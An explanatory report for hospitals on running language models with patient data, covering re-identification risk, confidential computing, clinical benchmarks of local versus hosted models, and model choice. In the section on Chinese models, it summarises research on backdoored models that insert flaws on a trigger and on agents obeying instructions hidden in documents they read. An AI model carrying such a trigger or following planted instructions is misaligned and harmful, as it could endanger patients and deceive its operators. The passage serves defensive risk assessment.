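The team then compared the guesses with a list of the hospital's patients and picked one person at random from those who matched. At best, the attack found the right patient 0.34% of the time. Guessing the most common answer for each attribute succeeded at most 0.0091% of the time, about 37 times less often.

The attack assumes that the attacker already has a complete list of the hospital's patients with those details, and identified notes to train on. Few outsiders have either, so one in 300 looks high for a stranger who finds a log of letters. The figure could also be too low, because the model was small and based on a 2018 design, and the attacker picked at random from the matches. Someone who also knew that a neighbour had been in hospital in March with heart failure would do far better. The risk is greatest for patients who have rare diseases or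 are well known.

Evidence from another hospital is more reassuring. The University of California, San Francisco, used Philter software to release more than 130 million notes from 2.75 million patients to its researchers. Hellemans and colleagues report that an outside audit found no leftover identifiers except in dates, and estimated that shifted dates put fewer than 0.025% of patients at risk. The two results do not conflict, because the audit looked mainly for identifiers the software had missed, while the NYU team tried to infer who the patient was from the rest of the note.

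A hospital can estimate the risk of a patient being identified before it sends anything. *PrivMeSA* has a language model read all the messages sent out during one emergency visit and extract clues such as age, vital signs and main complaint. Its software then counts how many of 205,504 patients in a research database match, and treats ten or fewer as a warning. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* describes a stricter method that produces a shortlist containing the true patient with a chosen level of confidence. If the shortlist for a letter has only three people, the hospital can remove more details or keep that letter on its own machines.

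### Renting machines and running the model on them

De-identification works badly when the task requires the whole record, such as finding a missed diagnosis in ten years of notes. The hospital then has to send everything and decide whose machines to send it to.

Using a hosted model through the hospital's own cloud account is the smallest change. For most models, an outside company can still read the letter, but it is the cloud company instead of the model's developer.

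A hospital can go further by renting a virtual machine with a graphics processor and installing an open-weight model on it. The cloud company then supplies only the computer, so no model provider logs or reviews the text, and nobody can retire the model or change a feature without notice. This also suits researchers with MIMIC data, who can much more easily verify that nobody stores, reviews or trains on the text when they run the model themselves. Hellemans and colleagues worked this way, keeping the Antwerp notes in the hospital's secured research environment on Microsoft's cloud, although they built their tools for use on a hospital's own premises.

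In exchange, the hospital takes on the maintenance. If it leaves a port open to the internet or copies a disk image into the wrong account, the cloud company is not to blame. The hospital still needs a BAA or a processor contract with the company, because the letters are on the company's machines.

The company also keeps the technical ability to read the data. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) explains that anyone with enough privileges on the underlying computer can read the prompts and answers in a rented machine's memory, and so can the software that manages the virtual machines.

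### Confidential computing and remote attestation

*Confidential computing* is meant to stop the cloud company from reading patient data during processing. The processor encrypts the memory of the hospital's virtual machine with keys that never leave the chip, so the cloud company's software can read only scrambled data. Recent Nvidia graphics processors can join the protected area, and the hardware encrypts the traffic between them and the main processor. The chip decrypts the data internally and computes on them normally, whereas homomorphic encryption computes on encrypted data, which can slow a computation down 10,000 times according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025).

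The hospital has to know that it is talking to such a machine and not to an ordinary one pretending. *Remote attestation* provides the evidence, in this order:

1. When the virtual machine starts, the hardware records a *measurement*, a digital fingerprint of the software it loads.
2. The chip signs the fingerprint with a key that traces back to its manufacturer. The graphics processor signs a report of its own.
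3. The hospital's software checks the signatures and compares the fingerprint with the one it expects.
4. If everything matches, the hospital opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected memory, and sends the letter.

Attestation proves that a genuine chip is running in protected mode and started with a particular set of software, but not that the software is harmless. A program that writes every prompt to an unprotected disk will pass the check if its fingerprint is the expected one, so someone must first examine the software and determine its fingerprint. The most common arrangement protects a whole virtual machine, so the operating system must be examined too. Chrapek and colleagues point out that users of this arrangement must also encrypt the disk themselves.

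A hospital gets this assurance only if it checks the evidence itself, because if the cloud company does the checking and reports that the evidence passed, the hospital is trusting the cloud company again. A hospital buying "confidential AI" should ask the vendor whether the hospital's own software can verify the attestation before each connection, and who decides which fingerprints are acceptable.

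### The cost in speed

Measured slowdowns vary a good deal, mostly because of the hardware and how well people set it up. Chrapek and colleagues at ETH Zurich found that Nvidia's H100 processors produced 4–8% less text per second in confidential mode. When they also ran Llama 2 models on Intel processors without a graphics processor, throughput fell by less than 10% and delays grew by up to 20%.

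*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports a larger slowdown on a single H100 rented from Google's cloud. In confidential mode, the first word of an answer arrived 22% later with Mistral 7B and 28% later with Qwen3-30B. Ordinary mode produced 18% more text in total with Mistral and 21% more with Qwen3. The larger model also reached its limit with fewer simultaneous users. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15–25% extra capacity as a starting point.

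Asad and Grunseid measured a speed loss of 1–3% on Nvidia's newer B200 processors with careful configuration, and 30–40% with software as it usually ships. They work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in a low figure, but they also published the higher one, which is probably closer to what a hospital would see in its first week. The slowdown matters little for discharge letters, since nobody minds waiting an extra fraction of a second. It matters more for a service that hundreds of staff use at once, where the hospital may need another processor.

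### Attacks on the hardware

Researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech have broken these protections on machines they had physical access to. SecurityWeek reports that they extracted secret keys from Intel's and AMD's versions, and that the stolen keys could also undermine Nvidia's. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that they also forged an attestation that passed at Intel's highest level of trust. Neither Intel nor AMD promises to prevent physical attacks like these, and AMD plans no update.

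The forgery is the worrying part, because a distant hospital has no other way to tell a protected machine from an unprotected one. But the attack requires physical access to the server, so a criminal on the internet, another customer of the same cloud or an administrator working from home cannot carry it out. Someone with access to the data centre could, so the protection still depends partly on the operator's guards and locks. Relying on those is reasonable with a large cloud company but risky with an unfamiliar firm that rents out cheap processors.

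### What each option removes and what it leaves

| Option | Exposure it removes | Exposure it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| De-identified letter sent to a hosted model | Most names, numbers and dates in the provider's memory and logs | Missed identifiers, and a medical story that may point to one person |
| Full letter, hosted model in the hospital's cloud account | The model's developer, for most models | The cloud company's memory and abuse-monitoring logs, and legal orders to that company |
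| Full letter, open-weight model on a rented machine | The developer and the provider's logs and reviewers | The operator's ability to read memory, legal orders, and the hospital's own mistakes |
| The same with confidential computing, if the hospital checks the attestation | The operator's administrators and other customers as well | People with physical access, flaws in the chips, and anything the hospital's own software stores |

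Confidential computing does little to reduce the legal work. The Ohio hospital still needs its BAA, since HHS requires one even when the company has no key. In Europe, confidential computing comes closer than an ordinary service to the safeguard regulators have asked for, because the cloud company does not hold the key. A court might still reject it, because the company owns the building where the attacks start. The hospital in Cologne should also check whether the cloud company's C5 attestation, an auditor's report unrelated to the chip's attestation, covers the confidential machines it wants to rent.

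## Testing how much capability a local model gives up

A hospital that runs a model on its own servers is limited to open-weight models, which do not include the strongest models. How much capability it gives up depends mostly on the task. Open-weight models have matched hosted ones at extracting labels from radiology reports, but the strongest hosted system is far ahead on long analyses that the model must plan itself.

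### Labels from radiology reports

Hospitals often need to turn free text into categories. A stroke researcher, for example, might want every head scan whose report describes fresh bleeding, and finding them by hand means reading thousands of reports.

*Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction* (Mansuri, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of this job at Emory University in Atlanta. The team compared GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, with Gemma-3-12B, an open-weight model that Google released in March 2025. The task was to identify whether a head-CT report described acute, subacute or chronic bleeding, or new bleeding on top of old. GPT-4o first labelled 2,000 de-identified reports, and the team then fine-tuned Gemma (trained it further) on those labelled examples. Three senior radiologists labelled another 100 reports for the test.

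The fine-tuned Gemma scored 0.845 and GPT-4o scored 0.850 on macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the four labels. Without fine-tuning, Gemma scored 0.667. The fine-tuned Gemma got all four labels right on 85 of the 100 reports, GPT-4o on 86, and the untuned Gemma on 66. When the team used a separate validation set to choose the amount of training data, as a hospital would have to, the fine-tuned model's macro-F1 was 0.812.

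These averages are less precise than they look because each label counts equally, yet only five test reports described subacute bleeding and six chronic bleeding. Judging by the scores for each label, about three-quarters of the improvement in macro-F1 came from the subacute label. The 19 extra reports that the fine-tuned model got completely right are better evidence that the training helped.

GPT-4o's accuracy also limited Gemma's, because Gemma was trained on GPT-4o's answers and reproduced its mistakes. Both models did badly on chronic bleeding, with F1 scores of 0.462 and 0.480, often because they confused it with old strokes or the after-effects of surgery.

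The method also sends reports to a hosted model once, to label them for training. A hospital that forbids this could have a larger open-weight model do the labelling on its own servers, although the Emory team did not test that. The team did have GPT-4o write 2,000 invented reports modelled on real ones. Gemma trained on those scored 0.645 at best, no better than without training, and one version reported bleeding in 8 of 19 reports that described none. Invented notes worked much better for the Dutch de-identification tools in Antwerp, so a hospital would have to test them on its own task.

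*Who labels best?* (Fink, Bischoff and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 models on an easier job, using 2,923 CT reports on pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Radiologists around Heidelberg had written the reports with a fixed template. Each report had 14 fields, such as the location of the clot.

The best of the 18 open-weight models, Falcon3-10b, reached an F1 of 0.98, the same as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which OpenAI released in April 2025. The weakest open-weight model, a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 0.65. Eight radiologists who copied out the same fields scored 0.92, and a simple program that looked for the template's exact wording scored 0.81.

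The best arrangement ran the simple program first and used a language model only where the program failed. It scored 0.99 and cut calls to the model by 86%. The study's design somewhat favours this arrangement, because the answer key used the program's output for every field it extracted cleanly, and radiologists checked only the fields where it failed. The team audited 400 of the fields the program had extracted cleanly and found no mistakes. For reports written to a template, a hospital may need a language model only for the fields that a simple program fails to extract, and a modest local model will be enough for those.

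### Questions about a whole record

Doctors also want to ask questions about a long record, such as when a patient's cancer was first diagnosed. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) tested offline open-weight models on 1,664 such questions. The records, mostly in Finnish, belonged to 183 patients who had been screened or treated for breast cancer.

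Llama-3.1-70B, from July 2024, answered 95.3% correctly. Qwen3-30B, a smaller model from July 2025, scored 95.1%. Small models varied more. Llama-3.1-8B scored 79.9%, while a Qwen3 model half its size and a year newer scored 91.1%. The team did not test a hosted model, but one could have scored at most 4.7 points higher than Llama-3.1-70B.

About 2.9% of the best model's answers contained a clinically significant error, so roughly six in ten of its wrong answers could have affected care. Rewording a question sometimes turned a correct answer into a clinically significant error. Accuracy also varied widely between questions, which the overall figures don't show. The models' accuracy ranged from 4.7% to 98.7% on whether a patient had received treatment such as chemotherapy before surgery.

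### Small models on a hospital's French records

*“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital* is the most discouraging of these studies. The Lausanne team tested six open-weight models of 8 to 24 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B and a Mistral Small model from January 2025. The models received instructions in a prompt but no examples or extra training.

| Task | Test material | Result |
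|---|---|---|
| Find a planted fact | 500 discharge letters, half with two nonsense sentences about a purple dinosaur | Best F1 99.81% (Llama-3.1-8B) |
| Find identifiers | 3,687 annotated records | Best F1 0.34, against 0.94 for a fine-tuned RoBERTa, an older and smaller kind of model that labels text |
| Find side effects of immunotherapy | 400 letters from the cancer department | Best F1 0.35 (Phi-4) |
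| Translate letters into English | 20 letters, rated by clinicians | No invented content from Mistral Small; some in 11 of 20 letters from the worst model |
| Rewrite a letter for the patient | 14 letters, rated by two clinicians | Clinicians dissatisfied with readability |
| Suggest diagnoses and treatment | 10 neurology cases, rated by three clinicians | No model rated "satisfied" on any criterion |

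The doctor in Ohio wants a letter rewritten for her heart-failure patient. In the test, none of the rewritten letters was easier to read than the original on an automatic readability score, and the clinicians also marked the models down on treatment plans and instructions to patients. A hospital that installed one of these models to rewrite letters would probably have made them worse.

Summaries for doctors also scored badly, but that result means less because the team measured how many word sequences they shared with a reference text, a method that penalises good paraphrases.

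Falcon3, which tied with GPT-4.1 in Heidelberg, found none of the patients' names in Lausanne and scored 0.23 on side effects. In Heidelberg it only had to copy values from a template into a fixed list of options, whereas the Lausanne records were ordinary French prose. Medical training did not reliably help either. Meditron3-8B, a model adapted for medicine, gave "John Doe" as the patient's name in every record.

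The study included no hosted model, so it cannot show how far local models trail hosted ones. It also used models that are now old, and examples in the prompt would probably have improved the weakest results. In the Finnish study, the newer Qwen3 model did much better than Llama-3.1-8B, which suggests that small models have improved quickly. The Lausanne results are still a good reason not to judge a small model by how well it finds a planted sentence.

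### Diagnosing common emergencies

The best evidence for local models in diagnosis comes from a Dresden team's paper, *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* (Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, September 2026). The team built an *agent*, a model that works through a task in several steps and can use tools. The agent questioned a simulated patient, requested examination findings, blood tests and scan reports from the record, and then gave a diagnosis. The team tested it on 551 cases from MIMIC, the Boston dataset, covering seven common conditions such as appendicitis, pneumonia and urinary tract infection.

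Qwen-3.5, an open-weight model from early 2026, was right in 90.0% of cases. GPT-5.2, a hosted model that OpenAI released in December 2025, was right in 90.7%. Three other open-weight models scored between 85.3% and 89.7%. All five models ran in the same software, so this comparison is fairer than most.

The scores of Qwen-3.5 and GPT-5.2 differ by about four cases. With 551 cases, each score has a margin of error of roughly 2.5 points either way, so the models could be tied or either could have a small lead. "Local" also means something different here than in Lausanne, because the Qwen model has 397 billion parameters and needs data-centre hardware that many hospitals do not own.

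#### The rule for passing cases to clinicians

Zhang and colleagues also wanted to know which diagnoses a doctor should check. They ran each case five times and had a second program convert the five diagnoses into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The program compared every pair of diagnoses and averaged the similarities into a score between 0 and 1. The agent kept cases that scored at least 0.90, and the rest went to a clinician.

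They developed this rule with GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model from 2025, and not with Qwen-3.5. Over the five runs, GLM-4.5-Air was right on 499 of the 551 cases. The split was as follows:

- The agent kept 272 cases (49.4%) and got 269 of them right, or 98.9%.
- Clinicians received the other 279 cases. The agent had been right on 230 of those, or 82.4%.

The rule therefore sent 49 of the 52 wrong diagnoses to clinicians. They would need to know that about one in six of the diagnoses they received was wrong, because a doctor used to an agent that is right 90% of the time may check too lightly. No doctor would routinely review the three wrong diagnoses that the agent kept. Because the agent kept only 272 cases, its true accuracy on such cases could plausibly be as low as 97%.

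The rule takes about five times as much computing as a single run. The agent kept seven wrong diagnoses with three runs and one with ten. A threshold chosen for one set-up does not carry over to another. When the team swapped in a different program for comparing diagnoses, the share of cases kept at a threshold of 0.85 rose from 62.6% to 73.9%, with no gain in accuracy.

A model's confidence is a worse guide to its accuracy than agreement between runs. In a stress test, the team withheld the patient's history, which led the simulated patient to make up symptoms. Accuracy fell from 90.6% to 70.2% and agreement between runs fell sharply, but the probabilities that the model assigned to its own words barely changed, and for pneumonia they rose.

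Jakob Kather, the study's senior author, says in idw's *Dresdner Forschende entwickeln lokalen KI-Agenten zur verlässlichen Unterstützung medizinischer Entscheidungen* (2026) that such systems should support doctors' decisions but never take them over completely. That caution is justified because the study was a simulation, and nobody has yet measured how the rule affects real patients or doctors' workload.

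### Harder cases

Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, ran the same 551 cases with a Qwen-3.5 model of 4 billion parameters, about a hundredth of the size of the larger model. It got 84.0% right, only six points lower, which suggests that much of this test is easy.

Qiu and colleagues, who work at West China Hospital and the device maker Mindray, then tested the models on 274 cases from VivaBench, a set of difficult cases from published reports across many specialties. The 4-billion-parameter model got 48.2% right, a local 27-billion-parameter model got 66.8%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which they reached through the cloud, got 73.4%. The gap between the smallest model and the cloud model was 25 points, after being small on common emergencies.

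Upgrading the model did not make unsupervised use safe. When each system kept only the half of the cases with the strongest evidence, even the cloud model got just 86.1% of them right, well below the team's target of 95%. On the full VivaBench set of 990 cases, Zhang and colleagues' large Qwen model got 72.2% right, close to the cloud model's score on the smaller set. A hospital with enough hardware may therefore give up little accuracy on this test compared with a mid-range hosted model. Neither team tested any of the strongest hosted models on these cases.

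### Long analyses

The widest gap is in work that takes many steps. *ClinLens* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 126 tasks built from MIMIC's records, notes, heart tracings and scans. In one task, a system compares two ways of predicting which patients will deteriorate, using only evidence from the first 24 hours of an admission. It must find the right patients and admissions, line up data recorded at different times, write and run the analysis, and submit its working files with the answer. The reference solutions take 37 steps on average.

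Zhu and colleagues report one score for correct final answers and another, the *strict pass*, that also requires valid working, including the right patient, admission and time window.

| Model | Access | Software around the model | Correct answers | Strict passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | Hosted | Codex | 54.0% | 29.4% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | Hosted | Codex | 15.0% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | Hosted | Reflexion | 15.0% | 7.9% |
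| Gemini-3.7-Flash | Hosted | Reflexion | 18.1% | 7.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | Reflexion | 15.0% | 3.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Open-weight | Reflexion | 6.3% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.6-Sol reached 54.0% using Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, while GLM-5.2 reached 15.0% using Reflexion, a simpler research program that prompts a model to learn from its failed attempts. The open-weight results also come from earlier runs. Zhu and colleagues warn that their comparison does not separate the effect of the software from that of the model.

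In their table, GPT-5.6-Luna scored 15.0% in both programs, so Codex alone did not raise its score. This suggests most of GPT-5.6-Sol's lead comes from the model rather than Codex. It is not proof, because a stronger model may make better use of good software, and the team did not run GLM-5.2 in Codex.

The two cheaper-tier models, GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.7-Flash, got about as many answers right as GLM-5.2, although more of their working was valid. A hospital that insists on zero retention may have to use a weaker hosted model, and it should then compare its local model with that one.

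No system is ready to do this work alone. Even GPT-5.6-Sol produced valid working for fewer than a third of the tasks, though Zhu and colleagues chose tasks that earlier systems had found difficult. The most common first failure among the systems they analysed was linking data to the wrong patient or admission, which can still produce a believable answer. In one group of tasks, 91.7% of the answers were correct but none had valid working.

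### A tie with an older model

None of the ties described above involved a hosted model as recent as GPT-5.6-Sol or Claude Fable 5.2. GPT-4o is now two and a half years old, and GPT-5.2 is a year old. Publishing in medical journals adds to the lag. The Heidelberg team tested GPT-4.1 in May 2025 and published the results a year later. Two medical systems, one of them the basis for the Dresden agent, were already running on outdated models when they appeared in *Nature* in June 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*.

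A tie is more likely to hold against today's models when the task leaves little room for improvement. If an open-weight model already scores 0.98 on template fields, a stronger hosted model can add very little. The same is probably true of simple questions about a record. A tie is much less likely to hold for rare diseases and long analyses, where all the models still make many mistakes and the better ones score higher.

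Open-weight models have improved as well. On a second Dresden test of four abdominal conditions, Qwen-3.5 scored 83.8%, up from the previous open-weight best of 70.5%, set by Gemma 3. A hospital that rejected local models in 2024 has good reason to reconsider them, and one that chose a local model because it matched GPT-4o should check how much capability it is now giving up.

### How published tests mislead

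Published scores also differ from the results a hospital will get because researchers choose cases that suit a test. In the Emory sample, 81 of the 100 reports described bleeding, far more than in ordinary practice. In the Dresden set, every patient had one of seven conditions, while an emergency department also sees patients with indigestion, panic attacks or nothing seriously wrong. A model that wrongly finds disease in healthy people would therefore do more harm in a hospital than you would expect from its test score.

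The answer key may be wrong too. Zhang and colleagues had physicians review 181 of their cases without knowing which diagnosis came from the agent. In 4.4% of them, the physicians accepted the agent's diagnosis although it disagreed with the hospital's label. In one case, the agent had correctly named a condition for which the billing system had no code. Mistakes like these limit the score any model can reach, so a stronger model may look no better than a weaker one.

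A model sometimes scores well because the test is easier than it sounds. Qiu and colleagues tested whether their 4-billion-parameter model could distinguish two types of liver cancer in 181 patients at their own hospital. It got 92.3% right, but so did a rule that searched the imaging reports for cancer terms. Among the half of cases with the strongest evidence, the model got 98.9% right, but every one of those patients had the more common type. The model had mostly been relying on the radiologists' conclusions, since its accuracy on those cases fell to 94.5% when the team removed the conclusions from the reports and to 84.6% without any imaging.

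Average scores can also hide lower accuracy in important patient groups. The Dresden agent was less accurate for older patients than for younger adults on both of its MIMIC tests. The team could not tell whether the model or more complicated illness caused the gap, but a hospital whose typical patient is 71 should expect lower scores than the published ones.

A model may also have read public cases during training, including the published case reports that VivaBench is built from. A hospital's own records have never been on the internet, so testing on them avoids this risk.

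### A hospital's own test

The Lausanne study recommends that each institution define its task, collect its own records, score the answers in several ways and then study the failures. A hospital choosing a model for discharge letters could apply this as follows.

1. **Decide what would change the choice.** Before seeing any results, the hospital writes down how much worse the local model may be. It might accept up to five more unusable letters in every hundred in exchange for keeping the records in the building.
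2. **Draw the letters at random.** They should come from recent months and from every department that will use the tool, with extra letters from small departments. The people who write the prompts should work on a separate set, because a prompt tuned on the test letters will look better than it is.
3. **Run the exact systems that staff would use.** This includes the prompt, the software and any compression. In the Finnish study, storing Llama-3.1-70B's parameters with 8 bits each cut its accuracy from 95.3% to 65.1%, although a 4-bit version kept 92.1%. The hospital should include its present method too, such as a letter written by a doctor.
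4. **Hide the source.** Two clinicians grade each answer independently without knowing which system wrote it, in random order and in the same layout. A third settles disagreements. For diagnoses, clinicians should write down their own answer first, as the Dresden physicians did, so that a fluent explanation does not sway them.
5. **Grade the harm.** An awkward sentence and a tenfold dose error should not count as one mistake each. Three grades are usually enough: harmless, needs correcting, and could hurt the patient.
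6. **Compare letter by letter.** Both models rewrite the same letters, so that neither gets an easier set.

Sending real patient letters to a hosted model for testing requires the same contract and legal basis as routine use. A hospital that lacks these can have clinicians invent letters, but invented letters are usually tidier than real ones, so a weak model may do better on them than it would in practice.

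#### How many letters

When both models handle the same letters, only the letters where exactly one model failed help show which model is better. Suppose the hospital tests 200 letters, and the local model alone fails on 14 while the hosted model alone fails on 6. The hosted model is ahead by 8 letters, or 4 percentage points. McNemar's test, the standard method for paired results like these, compares that split with coin flips. A fair coin would split 20 letters at least as unevenly as 14 to 6 about 12% of the time, so the lead could easily be luck. With 400 letters and the same pattern, the split would be 28 to 12, and a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven less than 2% of the time.

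The hospital can estimate the number in advance. If *d* is the share of letters on which only one model fails, and *g* is the gap it wants to detect, it needs about

*n* = (1.96√*d* + 0.84√(*d* − *g*²))² ÷ *g*²

letters for an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level. With *d* at 10% and *g* at 4 points, as in the example, that is about 490 letters. A 10-point gap, with *d* at 16%, needs only about 125.

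Failing to find a gap does not prove that the models are equal. The Emory comparison had only 100 reports, so it could have missed a difference of a few points. If the two models are truly equal and *d* is 10%, the hospital needs about 2.8² × *d* ÷ 0.05², or 315, letters to show that the local model is no more than 5 points worse. At five minutes per answer, two clinicians who each grade both models' answers would spend about 105 hours in total. That is a serious commitment, but a small one compared with the consequences of using the wrong system for several years.

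Harmful errors need separate treatment because they are rare. By the rule of three, if a test finds none in *n* letters, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*. Finding none in 315 letters is therefore compatible with a harmful error in almost 1% of letters, or nearly two a day at a hospital that sends 200 letters a day. A doctor should still read every letter, even when the model has passed the test.

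#### Answers that nobody checks

Some hospitals will want the tool to handle part of the work without review, such as labelling old reports. Qiu and colleagues describe how a hospital can set the threshold locally. It takes 120 to 300 of its own cases with known answers, ranks them by a reliability score, and accepts a share fixed in advance, such as the top half. It then calculates the Wilson lower bound, a cautious estimate of accuracy among the accepted cases, and lets the tool work alone only if that estimate reaches the target.

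With 300 cases and a 95% target, the hospital would accept 150 and could allow at most three wrong answers among them. With 120 cases, it would accept 60 and could allow none. Fixing the share of cases to accept first is important because the team found that searching the same cases for the most generous threshold produced one that often failed on new cases.

To get the score without running each case five times, the researchers hid the model's diagnosis and reasoning and asked the same model whether the evidence alone was enough to support a diagnosis. On the 551 common emergencies, this method matched the accuracy of five runs with about 80% less computing. On the difficult cases, none of the systems passed even when the team lowered the target to 90%, and the procedure sent every case to a doctor.

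## Choosing a local model, sizing the hardware and working out the cost

A hospital can only run a model that fits in its computers' memory, so it has to choose the model and the hardware together. A large model needs a lot of memory even if only one doctor uses it once a day, and the graphics cards that supply this memory make up most of the hardware's price.

### The main open-weight models

Most large open-weight models now use a *mixture-of-experts* design, in which the network contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The total number of parameters determines how much memory the model needs, while its speed depends largely on how many are active for each token.

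The table gives one or two examples from each main family.

| Model | Developer | Parameters (active per token) | Weights at 4 bits each | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 2 26B | Google, US | 25.2 billion (3.8 billion) | 13 GB | Google's health-model terms |
| Gemma 4 26B | Google, US | 25.2 billion (3.8 billion) | 13 GB | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | Alibaba, China | 57 billion (3.8 billion) | 28 GB | Apache 2.0 |
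| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI, US | 117 billion (5 billion) | 59 GB | Apache 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek, China | 671 billion (37 billion) | 336 GB | MIT |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot, China | 1 trillion (32 billion) | 500 GB | Modified MIT |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral, France | About 1 trillion | 500 GB | Mistral's terms for this release |
| Ergo | Amazon, US | 1.1 trillion (55 billion) | 550 GB | Amazon's own |

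DeepSeek and Moonshot have since released newer models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3.1 Pro. Sizes and licences change between versions, so a hospital should check both for the exact version it downloads.

A model's name can also understate its size. Faisal (2026) explains in *Alibaba Open-Sources Qwen4-35B-A3B, the First Open Qwen 4 Model* that the model has about 35 billion main parameters and roughly 20.5 billion more in tables that represent short sequences of tokens. Qwen's download page therefore lists 57 billion. A buyer who relied on the name would underestimate the size of the files by more than a third.

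Most hospitals can't run the three largest models on their own servers. TrustList's *Ergo* gives the size of Amazon's most compressed version as 626 GB, which would leave 14 GB free on a server with eight 80 GB cards. Amazon optimised Ergo for its own chips, so TechCrunch, quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), doubts that other companies will find it easy to run at first. Amazon also hosts Ergo with zero data retention, but a hospital that uses the hosted version still sends its records to an outside company.

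The published rankings of these models mostly concern programming. Amazon (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on three public tests of software and automation work, and that Ergo won on a private test drawn from Amazon's own business. A hospital can't tell from these results which model writes better discharge letters. Among the smaller models, Qwen4-35B-A3B scored higher than a much larger predecessor on a test of medical reasoning, according to Alibaba's own figures, reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *性能越级千亿模型，阿里正式开源Qwen4-35B-A3B* (2026).

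### Medical training and licences

MedGemma 2, which Google released on 3 December, is the only model in the table with extra medical training. *Introducing MedGemma 2* (Mohta and Golden, 2026) recommends it for clinical tools on servers or offline devices. *Google Launches MedGemma 2, Its Most Advanced Open Health AI Model Yet* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it scored 86.3% on a Google-run test of using medical tools and records, compared with 81.3% for the Gemma 4 model it derives from. Five points is a useful gain, but the Lausanne team found that medical training did not reliably help, so a hospital should test both models on its own letters. Google's guidance for earlier versions, *MedGemma*, says that their reading of medical images "isn't yet clinical-grade" and that developers need to validate the models for each use.

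Gemma 4 and Qwen4 come under Apache 2.0, which, like the MIT licence, lets a hospital use and modify the model with few conditions. MedGemma 2 comes under Google's own terms for health models. According to The Decoder, those terms require approval as a medical device before anyone uses the model directly for diagnosis or treatment, and developers must pass the restrictions on to recipients of their software. Rewriting a discharge letter is arguably neither diagnosis nor treatment, but a tool that suggests drugs clearly falls under the rule.

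Choosing Gemma 4 avoids that clause, but the national medical-device rules behind it can still apply to diagnostic software, whatever the model's licence.

Mistral released some earlier models under Apache 2.0 and others under terms that forbade commercial use, so a hospital that was allowed to use an older Mistral model can't assume it may also use Large 4.

### Why some organisations bar Chinese models

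Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, and some hospitals won't install them. If the server has no route to the internet, the model can't send patient letters to those companies, so that risk isn't a valid reason to refuse it.

Some of the reluctance to use DeepSeek's models comes from confusing them with its app. In early 2025 Texas, Taiwan and Australia barred DeepSeek from government devices, mainly because the app sends users' text to the company's servers in China. A DeepSeek model downloaded to a hospital's own server does not send text to the company.

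Other objections still apply to a model that runs offline. For example, its developer could have trained it to behave badly in response to a particular trigger. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. In a hospital, the equivalent might be a model that alters a dose when a certain phrase appears. The experiment showed that the technique works, but not that any company has used it. An American developer could use it just as easily.

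Chinese models may also be easier for outsiders to manipulate. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that agents built on a DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they read. This matters for a model that reads referral letters from outside and can use tools, because somebody could hide an instruction in a letter, but much less for one that only rewrites text for a doctor to check. The agency has an interest in American companies' success, and DeepSeek has since replaced the models it tested.

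A government customer or research funder may forbid Chinese software in its contract, and the hospital then has to comply whatever the technical evidence. Other hospitals that ban all Chinese models would give up Qwen-3.5, the most accurate open-weight model in the Dresden test of common emergencies.

### What provenance checks can show

A hospital can check that a downloaded model file is the one the developer posted. The developer or the download site publishes a *hash*, a short string computed from the file's contents, and the hospital's copy should produce the same hash. Staff should also choose a file format that holds only numbers, such as safetensors, because an older format used for many models can run code when a program opens the file. Some models come with their own loading scripts, which someone should read before running them.

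A model's name may not show which model it was built from. Dennstädt, Fauser and colleagues (2025), in *Implementing a Resource-Light and Low-Code Large Language Model System for Information Extraction*, tested five open-weight models on mammography reports at Bern University Hospital. The best, Rombos, was made by further training Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Another, Li, was also based on Qwen2.5, and a third, Lamarck, was a blend of several models, including one from DeepSeek. A hospital that bars Chinese models therefore has to decide whether the bar covers models derived from them, and someone has to read each model's description closely to identify those models.

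None of these checks shows how a model behaves. A matching hash proves that nobody changed the file after the developer posted it, but that doesn't help a hospital that distrusts the developer. Developers rarely publish all their training data, and an ordinary test will miss a trigger unless the test happens to include it. A hospital should therefore treat every downloaded model as untrusted software, whatever country it comes from, and run it on a network where it can do little harm.

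### Memory for the weights

The memory that a model's weights need is easy to estimate:

*memory in GB = billions of parameters × bytes per parameter*

Developers usually publish weights with 16 bits, or 2 bytes, for each parameter. The Rombos model in Bern had 14.8 billion parameters, which comes to 29.6 GB, and the actual file was 29.57 GB.

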